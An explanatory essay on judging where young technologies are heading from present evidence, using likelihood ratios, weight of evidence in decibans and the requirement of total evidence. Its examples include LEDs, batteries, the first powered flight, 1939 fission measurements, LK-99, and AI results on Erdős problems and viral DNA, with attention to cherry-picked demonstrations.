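# How to judge where a young technology is heading from present evidence

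## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to weigh evidence?

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, or how widely people will use it at some later date. Engineers, investors and governments all do it because factories and laws take years to prepare. It is hardest when the technology is young, because the measurements may cover only a few years, many of the most striking demonstrations come from people with something to sell, and experts disagree about how much this evidence shows. Artificial intelligence is currently the most disputed case, but the same reasoning applies to lamps and batteries, where it is easier to follow.

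A technology's trajectory is the path of its capability over time, including the level, the rate of change, and any change in that rate. Claims about where a technology is heading often fail to separate three questions: what it can do now, how fast it is improving, and how far it will go. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one can be nearly useless for answering another.

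### What a dim lamp could show

In 1962 Nick Holonyak, an engineer at General Electric, built a light-emitting diode (LED) that gave off visible red light. Diodes of that generation produced roughly a tenth of a lumen, the unit of visible light, for each watt of electricity, while an ordinary filament bulb produced about 15. Manufacturers kept the bulb for ceiling lights and put the diode on instrument panels, which was the right choice given what each could do at the time. By the mid-2010s a good household LED lamp gave around 100 lumens per watt, while the filament bulb was still near 15. Efficiency in 1962 was therefore poor evidence of how far either device would improve, and ranking their prospects by it would have put the wrong one first.

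Lumens per watt is an indicator, a quantity that somebody measures. The target is the capability or event being forecast, here perhaps "LED lamps will replace filament bulbs in most homes". An indicator can improve without bringing the target closer. Red diodes became more efficient, but for three decades engineers had no bright blue diode from which to make a white lamp. Households also cared about price and the colour of the light. Efficiency was relevant but incomplete evidence for the forecast, as indicators usually are.

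Now for the speed. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the starting value is y₀ and the doubling time is T, the value after a time t is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T).

An increase from 0.1 to 100 lumens per watt is a factor of 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings. Over some fifty years, that averages about five years per doubling, though the actual pace varied. On an ordinary chart, steady growth at this rate looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. After twenty-five years the curve has reached only 3.2 lumens per watt, about 3% of its final height. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 0.1 to 1 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling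 time.

The straight line summarises how fast the LED improved, but it is a bad guide to how far the LED can go. A lamp that turned all its electricity into acceptable white light would give between 300 and 400 lumens per watt, depending on the colour quality required, because the human eye responds only so strongly to a watt of light. At 100 lumens per watt, the LED has already doubled ten times and has room for about two more doublings at most. This limit comes from the physics of light and the biology of the eye, and nobody could infer it from the fifty years of data. Growth usually bends into an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, as it nears such a ceiling.

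### Prior odds, posterior odds

If present performance and past speed are both imperfect evidence about the future, a forecaster needs a way to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Probability theory provides a way to do this with a single multiplication.

Suppose a new battery chemistry has reached the stage of a pilot factory, and we want to forecast whether it will undercut the price of current batteries within ten years. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If one in five earlier chemistries that reached a pilot factory went on to undercut the existing batteries within ten years, then the prior probability, meaning the probability before considering the new evidence, is 20%. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% corresponds to odds of 20:80,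 or 1:4.

The pilot factory then meets its planned output in its first year. Suppose that 60% of the chemistries that eventually succeed have such a first year, and only 20% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, here 60/20 = 3. The rule for combining it with the prior is a form of Bayes's theorem:

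posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Multiplying odds of 1:4 by three gives 3:4, which is three chances in seven, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer and shows why the rule works. Of 100 chemistries at this stage, 20 will succeed, and 12 of those will have a good first year. The other 80 will fail, but 16 of them will also have a good first year. So 28 chemistries will have a good first year, and 12 of those, or about 43%, will succeed.

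If failures are four times as common as successes, evidence that triples the odds of success still leaves a forecast of success more likely wrong than right. Failures show such evidence only a third as often as successes do, but there are so many more of them that they still make up most of the cases that show it.

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. A ratio of 2 would give 33%, and a ratio of 5 would give 56%. The prior is at least as uncertain, because it depends on which past cases count as comparable. *Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, notes the same difficulty in a criminal trial, where the initial probability of guilt is much smaller for a random person in the world than for a resident of the village where the crime took place. If the forecaster had compared the battery with every chemistry that ever worked in a laboratory, the base rate might have been 1%,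 and the same good year would have raised it to about 3%. The narrower comparison group is usually better, as long as the forecaster doesn't count the same fact twice. If the base rate already covers only batteries that reached a pilot factory, the existence of the pilot factory is not additional evidence.

### Weighing in decibans

Good had learned this way of reasoning while breaking codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. In 1941 Turing called the multiplier the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis. Statisticians now call it the Bayes factor, and in cases like the battery it is the likelihood ratio above. Good defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of that factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the rule becomes, in his words, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". It works like a pair of scales, with positive weights in one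 pan and negative in the other.

Good argued that the weight of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. It can't depend on the initial probability of the hypothesis, because then the same testimony would weigh differently for two jurors who began with different suspicions. It follows that the weight must rise with the ratio of those two probabilities of the evidence. If we also require separate weights to add up, the weight must be the logarithm of that ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

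Good argued against measuring evidence by how many percentage points it moves a probability, though people often talk this way. Moves from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the first requires evidence that triples the odds and the second requires proof. A 25-point increase from 90% is impossible. In the battery example, an observation with a ratio of 3 moves a forecaster who starts at 20% by 23 points and one who starts at 1% by about 2 points, even if they agree entirely about the evidence.

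Turing measured the weight of evidence in bans. One ban multiplies the odds by ten, and a tenth of a ban, called a deciban, multiplies them by about 5/4. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The battery forecast starts at −6.0 decibans and the good first year adds 4.8, giving −1.2, or odds of 3:4 as before.

Good's own example was a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each one adds 3 decibans to the hypothesis of loading. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a factor of 4/5, so it subtracts 1 deciban, and three such throws cancel one six. Six typical throws of a fair die, one six and five others, come to about −2 decibans, but an observer who heard only about the sixes would not learn this.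 Technology news has a similar problem of selective reporting. A quarter in which nobody beat the record seldom gets a headline, although it may be evidence too.

Weights can be added this way only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Three newspaper articles about one pilot factory count as one observation. When two pieces of evidence overlap, the second counts only for what it adds to the first. For example, if a supplier is dependable, a good second year is likely to follow a good first one whether or not the battery will ever be cheap, so the second year adds little evidence about the battery's future price.

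Good credits Turing with the result that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. With a fair die, the factor for loading is 2 one time in six and 4/5 five times in six, which averages to 1. Most experiments will count against a false hypothesis, but now and then one will count for it, sometimes heavily. A false forecast can therefore gain real support by chance. The remedy is more evidence, because the expected weight in favour of the truth is never negative.

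### The requirement of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap asked which evidence should go into this arithmetic. In *Inductive Logic and Science*, he held that a probability of this kind is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. "The probability that it will rain tomorrow is 1/5" is incomplete until someone adds the evidence, such as certain weather observations. Different observations may give a different figure, and both figures can be correct.

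That is awkward for anyone who has to act. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a logician, gave in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look then reveals a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king, which gives a probability of 1/5. Both calculations are correct, the first relative to the pack alone and the second relative to the pack and the mark.

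Carnap answered that anyone who applies a probability should base it on all the relevant evidence available, a rule known as the requirement of total evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* places the rule in his work of 1950 and classes it as part of the methodology of induction, so it governs how people use inductive logic and is not a theorem within it. In the 1950s, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why, if two probabilities are both correct, the one based on more evidence is the better guide.

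Good gave an answer in 1967, though Torsell shows that Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey had each reached something close to it decades earlier. The proof compares choosing now with looking at a free piece of evidence and then choosing. The battery example shows how it works. Suppose an investment gains 3 units if the chemistry succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. At a prior of 20%, the expected result is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so a sensible investor declines and gets zero. Now suppose the investor can first wait for the results of the pilot factory's first year, at no cost. In 28 cases out of 100 the year is good and the investor buys; 12 of those cases gain 3 and 16 lose 1, for a total gain of 20. In the other 72 the investor declines. Looking first is therefore worth 20/100, or 0.2 units, compared with zero for choosing now.

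Choosing the best action for each possible result never does worse, on average, than choosing one action for all of them. Free evidence has no value if no result would change the decision, and some value otherwise. Good treated the evidence a person already holds as a record they can consult for free, so the same proof covers Carnap's rule. The guarantee applies to the expected outcome, calculated with the chooser's own probabilities, so the good first year can still lead an investor into one of the 16 failures.

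Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, did not accept the rule as Carnap put it. He pointed out that weather forecasters do not write out all their evidence, that nobody does so while catching a ball, and that statisticians often leave some of their data unused because the full calculation is too unwieldy. He also found it suspicious that deductive logic needs no such principle. He instead kept track of which probabilities apply before the evidence arrives and which apply after, and this removes the apparent contradictions.

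Suppes is surely right that a complete list is impossible. For forecasting, a weaker version of the rule avoids his objections and is still demanding enough. It requires everyone to include any evidence that they have, know to be relevant, and could add with little effort. A case for rapid progress that lists every record but omits the failed replications breaks this rule, as does a sceptic's case that lists only the failures.

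### When an impressive observation weighs nothing

Suppose the battery company also shows a cell that stores more energy per kilogram than any before it. Suppose too that 95% of the chemistries that went on to succeed had produced a record cell by this stage, and so had 95% of those that failed, because nobody pays for a pilot factory without one. The likelihood ratio is then 95/95 = 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the new cell doesn't change the odds of success, even though engineers are right to be impressed by it.

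A record battery cell is impressive compared with what batteries could do last year, but a forecast requires a comparison between two accounts of the future. If both accounts made the record equally likely, it cannot help us choose between them, whether that likelihood was high or low. An event with a probability of 1% under either hypothesis is very surprising, but its likelihood ratio is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The record cell does not do this if every competing hypothesis predicted it equally well.

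The record cell is still useful evidence. Evidence always has weight for one hypothesis against another, and Good had a notation for this. The cell is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the chemistry does not work at all, and so about what the technology can do now, but it is not evidence about whether the battery will be cheap in ten years. Similarly, the glow of the 1962 lamp showed that such diodes could emit visible light, but not whether they would be used in ceiling lights.

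Much disagreement between forecasters is about the more easily overlooked half of the ratio, the probability of the observation if the forecast is false. A forecast can fail in many ways. The new battery might fail because it is hard to manufacture, in which case a good first year at the pilot factory would be unusual, so seeing one should be strong evidence for the forecast. Or it might fail because the old battery keeps getting cheaper, which could happen even if the pilot factory does very well. An optimist thinking of manufacturing trouble and a pessimist thinking of the old battery's falling price will draw different conclusions from the same factory report, and rereading it will not help them. They would do better to argue about how the forecast could fail and how probable each kind of failure is.

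### A distribution instead of a date

A forecast of when something will happen is better expressed as a probability distribution, which spreads the probability over all the possible times, including "never", than as a single date. People who ask about a technology's future usually want a date, but a single date is almost certain to be wrong, gives no idea by how much, and leaves out the possibility that the event never happens.

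It also gives evidence something to act on. The prior of 20% for the battery can be split by period, with a separate estimate for each of how probable a good first year would be:

| When the new battery undercuts the old one | Probability before | Probability of a good first year in that case | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 5% | 90% | 16% |
| In five to ten years | 15% | 50% | 27% |
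| Later or never | 80% | 20% | 57% |

Each new figure is the old one times the probability of the observation given that outcome, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The chance of success within ten years again comes to 43%. The probability of success within five years has more than tripled, while that for the following five years has not quite doubled. A forecaster who started with only "probably not within ten years" would end with the same sentence, which would show none of these changes.

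Carnap defined an estimate of a quantity as the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability on the evidence. This works well for a price but can fail for a date, because "never" has no number to average. For dates, a forecaster does better to state the chance that the event will have happened by each of several years. A single outcome can't show whether those chances were right. Carnap remarked of tomorrow's weather that "we shall not see a rain of probability 1/5", and a battery that arrives in year six neither proves nor refutes a forecast that gave it a 43% chance of arriving within ten years. Comparing many such forecasts with what happened can show whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable.

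The distribution matters most to people who have to make a decision. Two forecasters may both name 2036 as the middle of their range, while one thinks any year outside 2034 to 2038 is unlikely and the other sees a one-in-six chance of 2031 or earlier. If the narrow forecast is right, a carmaker about to sign a five-year contract for the old batteries can mostly ignore the risk that new ones will arrive before the contract ends. If the wide forecast is right, the carmaker should at least pay something for an exit clause.

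## When can one observation settle the matter?

The battery factory's good first year tripled the odds of success, and most single observations do no more than that, but occasionally one settles the question. On 17 December 1903, on a beach in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in twelve seconds. His flight proved that a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person under its own power, and no later crash could change that. Nine days earlier, a flying machine for which the US War Department had paid $50,000 had been catapulted from a houseboat and fallen into the Potomac. That crash showed only that one design, launched in one way, did not fly.

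The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses, explains why a success is so much stronger evidence than a failure. If a feat is impossible, a success has a probability of zero, so one genuine success proves the feat possible, whatever the prior odds. A failure is likely even when the feat is possible, because most attempts at anything difficult fail. If a competent team would manage a possible feat one time in ten, a failed attempt has a probability of 90% if the feat is possible and 100% if it is not, so it multiplies the odds that the feat is possible by 0.9. That is a change of about half a deciban, less than Good thought a person could notice. It takes 22 independent failures to cut the odds by a factor of ten.

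A failure is stronger evidence when success should have been easy. A working calculator always multiplies seven by eight correctly, so a single answer of 54 shows that a calculator is broken. Such tests are rare at the frontier of a technology, where nobody knows how often a capable system should succeed. People usually establish that something is impossible by arguing from theory. Centuries of failed perpetual-motion machines suggested that none would work, but the law of conservation of energy explained why further attempts would fail too.

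A demonstration therefore sets a lower bound on a technology's best performance. The first flight showed that an aeroplane could fly at least 120 feet, and by the end of the day Orville's brother Wilbur had flown 852 feet. The first flight disproved any claim that the limit was below 120 feet, but it didn't show how far Wilbur would fly or what the eventual limit would be. The best performance can also be very different from the usual one. A gust overturned the machine soon after Wilbur landed, and it never flew again.

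### From the event to the report

The Wright brothers' twelve-second flight was decisive because the belief it contradicted had ruled it out. Five local people watched, and one of them took a photograph, so they had no doubt that it had happened. The belief was also about powered flight itself. The flight would have been weak evidence about whether airlines would carry passengers across the Atlantic within forty years, because both an optimist and a pessimist on that question could have expected a short flight. An observation settles a question when the rival hypothesis made the observation very improbable, the report of it is reliable, and the result bears on the question.

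The reliability of the observation causes the most trouble, since few people who revise a forecast saw the event themselves. Many European aviators and much of the press, who had only reports to judge by, wrongly doubted the Wrights' flights until Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908.

Suppose researchers would report a capability with probability 0.9 if it is real and, through error, wishful thinking or fraud, with probability 0.02 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a report is then 0.9/0.02 = 45. A forecaster with a prior of 5%, or odds of 1:19, moves to odds of 45:19, or about 70%. An independent replication with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 45 again, to 2,025:19, or about 99%.

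The top of that fraction can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability of a false report, or 50 here. A genuine success would give an infinite ratio against "this cannot be done", but someone who only hears of it gets a ratio of at most 50, however surprising the news is. Researchers can raise the cap by making false reports rarer, for instance by designing an experiment in which the usual mistakes can't produce a positive result.

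The cap matters a great deal when the prior is very low. If only one such claim in 10,000 is true, the first report raises the probability to less than half of 1%, the replication raises it to about 17%, and a third report raises it to 90%. Replications must also be independent to have this much effect. If a second laboratory uses the first one's samples or its faulty method, it might repeat a false result half the time. The likelihood ratio for its report is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so a forecaster who had reached 70% rises to 81% instead of 99%.

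### Counting neutrons in 1939

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that a uranium nucleus had absorbed a neutron and split into two lighter nuclei. This splitting, called fission, released tens of millions of times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. But each fission used up a neutron, and uranium would be useless as a source of power if every neutron had to be supplied from outside.

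So physicists wanted to know how many new neutrons each fission released. Call the average number ν, and let p be the fraction of them that go on to split another nucleus. Each fission then leads to

k = ν × p

fissions in the next round, and after n rounds one fission has become kⁿ. Since p can't exceed 1, a value of ν below 1 would have meant that every chain of fissions died out, in any arrangement of materials that anyone could build. With ν = 2, a chain sustains itself once half of the new neutrons find another nucleus to split. If nearly all of them do, eighty rounds of doubling produce about 10²⁴ fissions, enough to consume roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

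Three groups measured the neutrons released by uranium fission in the first months of 1939. In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski put a neutron source in a tank of dissolved uranium salt, measured how neutron density fell with distance, and repeated the measurement with a salt that contained no uranium. Far from the source there were more neutrons in the uranium tank, even though uranium also absorbs them. At Columbia University in New York, Herbert Anderson, Enrico Fermi and Henry Hanstein found more neutrons in a tank of water when uranium was present. Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn, also at Columbia, exposed uranium to slow neutrons and watched for fast ones with a detector that slow neutrons could not set off. When they screened the uranium with cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, most of the signal disappeared.

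The Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, and the Paris group estimated 3.5, give or take 0.7. The modern figure is about 2.4. The early estimates differed by nearly a factor of two, so they could not settle the exact number. But all three results were very improbable if fission released fewer than one neutron on average, which was the hypothesis being tested. The methods also differed enough that a mistake in one was unlikely to recur in the others, so the results were nearly independent.

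They did not determine p. Most uranium nuclei are uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, and neutrons are also lost in the surrounding material. That summer Anderson, Fermi and Szilard used some 200 kilograms of uranium oxide to measure how many neutrons uranium emits for each slow neutron it absorbs, whether or not the absorption causes fission. They found about 1.2, or perhaps 1.5 after a correction. They concluded that a chain reaction was possible if some material could slow the neutrons down without absorbing many, but were unsure whether ordinary water would do. It does not work with natural uranium. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942 using hundreds of tons of graphite, with k at about 1.0006. Whether a bomb could be built depended on whether anyone could produce enough of a purer material, and the 1939 counts had little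 bearing on that.

### The superconductor that was not

In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in Seoul posted two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about LK-99, a lead mineral in which copper had replaced some of the lead. They claimed that it conducted electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. Every established superconductor needs either cold or enormous pressure. Their two main observations were that the resistance fell sharply near 105 °C and that a flake of the material partly rose above a magnet, with one edge still touching it.

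Laboratories around the world made their own samples within weeks, and most found no superconductivity. At first these failures settled little, because the recipe was loose and produced a mixture of substances, so a team could easily have missed the right one. Ten failures by teams that share one incomplete recipe are also much weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

Physicists settled the matter by explaining the Seoul group's observations. A team at Peking University found that its own flakes half-rose above a magnet because they were ferromagnetic, like iron, but more weakly. The recipe also leaves copper sulphide behind, and a group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing showed that when copper sulphide changes crystal structure, its resistance drops steeply, near the temperature at which the Seoul group had seen a drop. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew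 pure LK-99 crystals, free of copper sulphide, and found that they were insulators.

By mid-August, both original observations were about as probable without superconductivity as with it. Their likelihood ratio had fallen to roughly 1, so the claim was no more probable than it had been before them, and the prior probability of a room-temperature superconductor is very low. Szilard and Zinn had designed their experiment so that the most obvious mistake could not produce the signal, a safeguard the Seoul measurements lacked.

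### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems in mathematics should be a good test of the common view that the AI language models behind chatbots only repeat answers people have already written down, but the early reports were unreliable. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's researchers had presented the result as a discovery, but it came from a literature search that found existing work, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

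In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published a much stricter test. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none.

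One of the two solutions concerns how many colours it takes to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces come close enough, three colours are always enough.

If a model could only repeat known answers, this result would be extremely improbable. Nobody had a proof for it to repeat, and the published guess was wrong. When Epoch gave the model the problem again, it succeeded in all six attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, which is hard to reconcile with copying.

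The chance of a false report is also very small. A separate program rechecks each proof in isolation and accepts it only if the theorem is identical to Epoch's own statement of the problem. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematicians' question. Most of the statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains; Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain. A problem might also have a published solution that everybody has overlooked. The Decoder reports that this has happened several times with easier Erdős problems, but it is less likely with problems that specialists have worked on for decades.

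A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that the model recombines known techniques and adds no important idea of its own. Adamczewski and Bloom do not claim to have refuted this, but they point out that human solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas too, and that experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

The same run is only weak evidence about reliability. Two successes in 68 are compatible with an underlying success rate from under 1% to about 10%, even if we treat the 68 as a random draw from all hard problems, which they are not. The zeros are even weaker evidence of inability. A model that solves 3% of such problems on average would have about a one in eight chance of solving none of the 68.

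A failure here could also have several causes other than a lack of mathematical ability. For example, a model may find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI reports that when an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another famous Erdős question, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch found that the same version of Astra could solve three more of the problems when given larger budgets and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the benchmark, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The earlier "2 of 68" therefore held up as a lower bound on what AI could do, but a forecaster who took it as the limit was wrong before the end of the next month.

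### A repeat in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a biological discovery that it credited to its AI model Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes, was first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

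About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents that plan and carry out their own steps, spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 and picked out 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a string of repeats beside an unusual enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* reports laboratory work by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues showing that the repeats are highly active during infection. The researchers don't yet know what the system does. The enzyme was already known, as NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* notes, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first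 to recognise the repeats and a partner protein as parts of one system.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He did not accuse the company of taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He suggested that either the information had somehow reached the model in training or, as he thought more plausible, the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

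Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that agents that can notice such oddities unaided would have reported this one with probability 0.5, and agents that can't would have reported it with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 50. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that knowledge of the system reached the agents by some other route, in which case either kind would report the oddity half the time. The probability for the less able agents rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.11, and the ratio falls below 5. Even if the report is true, a moderate chance of another route to the result limits the evidence just as a moderate chance of a false report does.

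Anthropic has evidence against a leak from the dissertation. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This doesn't rule out a leak, because a model that had learned the finding in training might also look harder at the right place. The evidence has less bearing on how far the instructions steered the search. An outside group could test both suspicions by repeating the search with the same instructions and a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his drafts.

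If Mestre is right that the findings match, his account weakens the claim that Claude discovered something on its own but strengthens the claim that the biological system exists, since two groups have now described it. Neither group's work shows that the system can edit genes, the goal that interested investors and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised when he announced the result. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. The episode supports fairly well the claim that AI agents can find an unusual pattern in a very large amount of DNA when experts have set up the search. The Erdős result supports more because Bloom had published the list of open problems and Epoch had fixed what would count as a solution.

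### What a demonstration leaves open

Even when a demonstration is beyond dispute, a forecaster will usually want to know what it costs to repeat. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of one solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%, and think that may be modest for an important open problem. All their attempts, including failures, cost over $220,000 in total and solved five problems. The score also depends on the price limit. In the main run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, but they didn't count it because the attempt had cost $405. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three.

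Reliability can differ greatly from one problem to the next. Of the five problems Astra solved, it succeeded in every attempt at two, in two of four attempts at a third, and in one of three attempts at each of the others. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 further problems. Its average success rate of 3% describes none of these groups, and someone with a new problem cannot know in advance which group it belongs to.

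Breadth is harder to judge from a few successes, because whoever sets a test chooses what goes into it. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern one type of number set, a favourite subject of his, and the test could include only problems that someone could state in Lean. The test also supplied the questions, and in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work in biology lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

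A single demonstration can't establish how fast a technology is advancing, because measuring a rate takes at least two observations. The neutron counts of 1939 came less than four years before a working reactor, while the red light-emitting diode of 1962 came about half a century before a good household LED lamp. Both results were genuine, but nobody could have predicted from either one how long the wait would be.

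## How do you collect evidence without cherry-picking?

Thomas Bloom chose his 68 conjectures before the test began, so we know that Astra failed at 66 of them in the main run. Most news about AI and mathematics leaves out how many problems the AI failed to solve. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that developers announce their successes and not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also noted that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what those attempts cost, or how much human mathematicians helped.

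Cherry-picking means choosing evidence after seeing which conclusion it supports. It is one cause of selection effects, the distortions that arise because some results are more likely than others to reach us. Selection effects can occur without anyone being dishonest, and in simple cases we can calculate how large the distortion is.

### One success in how many tries?

Suppose system A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and system B 10% of the time, and we don't know which one a company is demonstrating. The company announces a single trial, runs it in front of an audience, and succeeds. A was six times as likely to succeed, so the odds that the system is A rise by a factor of six.

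Now suppose the company makes 20 attempts in private and shows the audience a recording of one that worked. System A would almost certainly succeed at least once, since its chance of failing all 20 times is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. System B would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.14, or roughly half a deciban, although the audience has watched the same success.

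| Private attempts | Chance that A has a success to show | Chance that B has one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 1.14 |

An audience that doesn't know the number of attempts has to average over the possibilities. If one attempt and 20 attempts seem equally likely, the success has a likelihood ratio of (0.6 + 1)/(0.1 + 0.88), or about 1.6. The ratio would be 6 if the audience knew there had been only one attempt, so even a moderate suspicion of hidden failures removes most of the evidence.

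A full record would be far more informative. If the company reports exactly one success in 20 tries, the success still multiplies the odds of A by six, but each of the 19 failures multiplies them by 0.4/0.9. Together, the 20 results favour B by about 800,000 to 1. Announcing trials beforehand helps only because it assures outsiders that they are seeing the full record.

AI's success rates on hard open problems are low where somebody has counted the attempts. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives the rate as one to two percent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures and dealt with 13 of them. But 13/700 is not a success rate, because in eight of the 13 cases the researchers had located a solution already in print,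 and nobody had checked independently that all 700 were still open.

The success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly rewriting computer programs, tried 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved but not published, and at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of them. "AI succeeds on 1% of research problems" and "AI succeeds on 70%" both have a denominator, but either would mislead a reader who saw only that figure.

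### Other things to pick

People often cite the age of an open problem to make an example sound impressive. According to The Decoder, Tao points out that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious attention. So a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because it was hard or because mathematicians ignored it.

Analysts can also cherry-pick the indicator. There are hundreds of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems), and somebody who looks at enough of them will find one where scores have risen steeply and one where they have hardly moved. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a public leaderboard that gave 4,576 models six scores each. The model with the best unweighted average came 441st in mathematics. When they weighted the six scores at random, a different model came first 38% of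 the time.

The choice of system is easier to overlook, because a study can describe its own test correctly and still mislead people about the technology. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 12,668 academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about "AI" in general.

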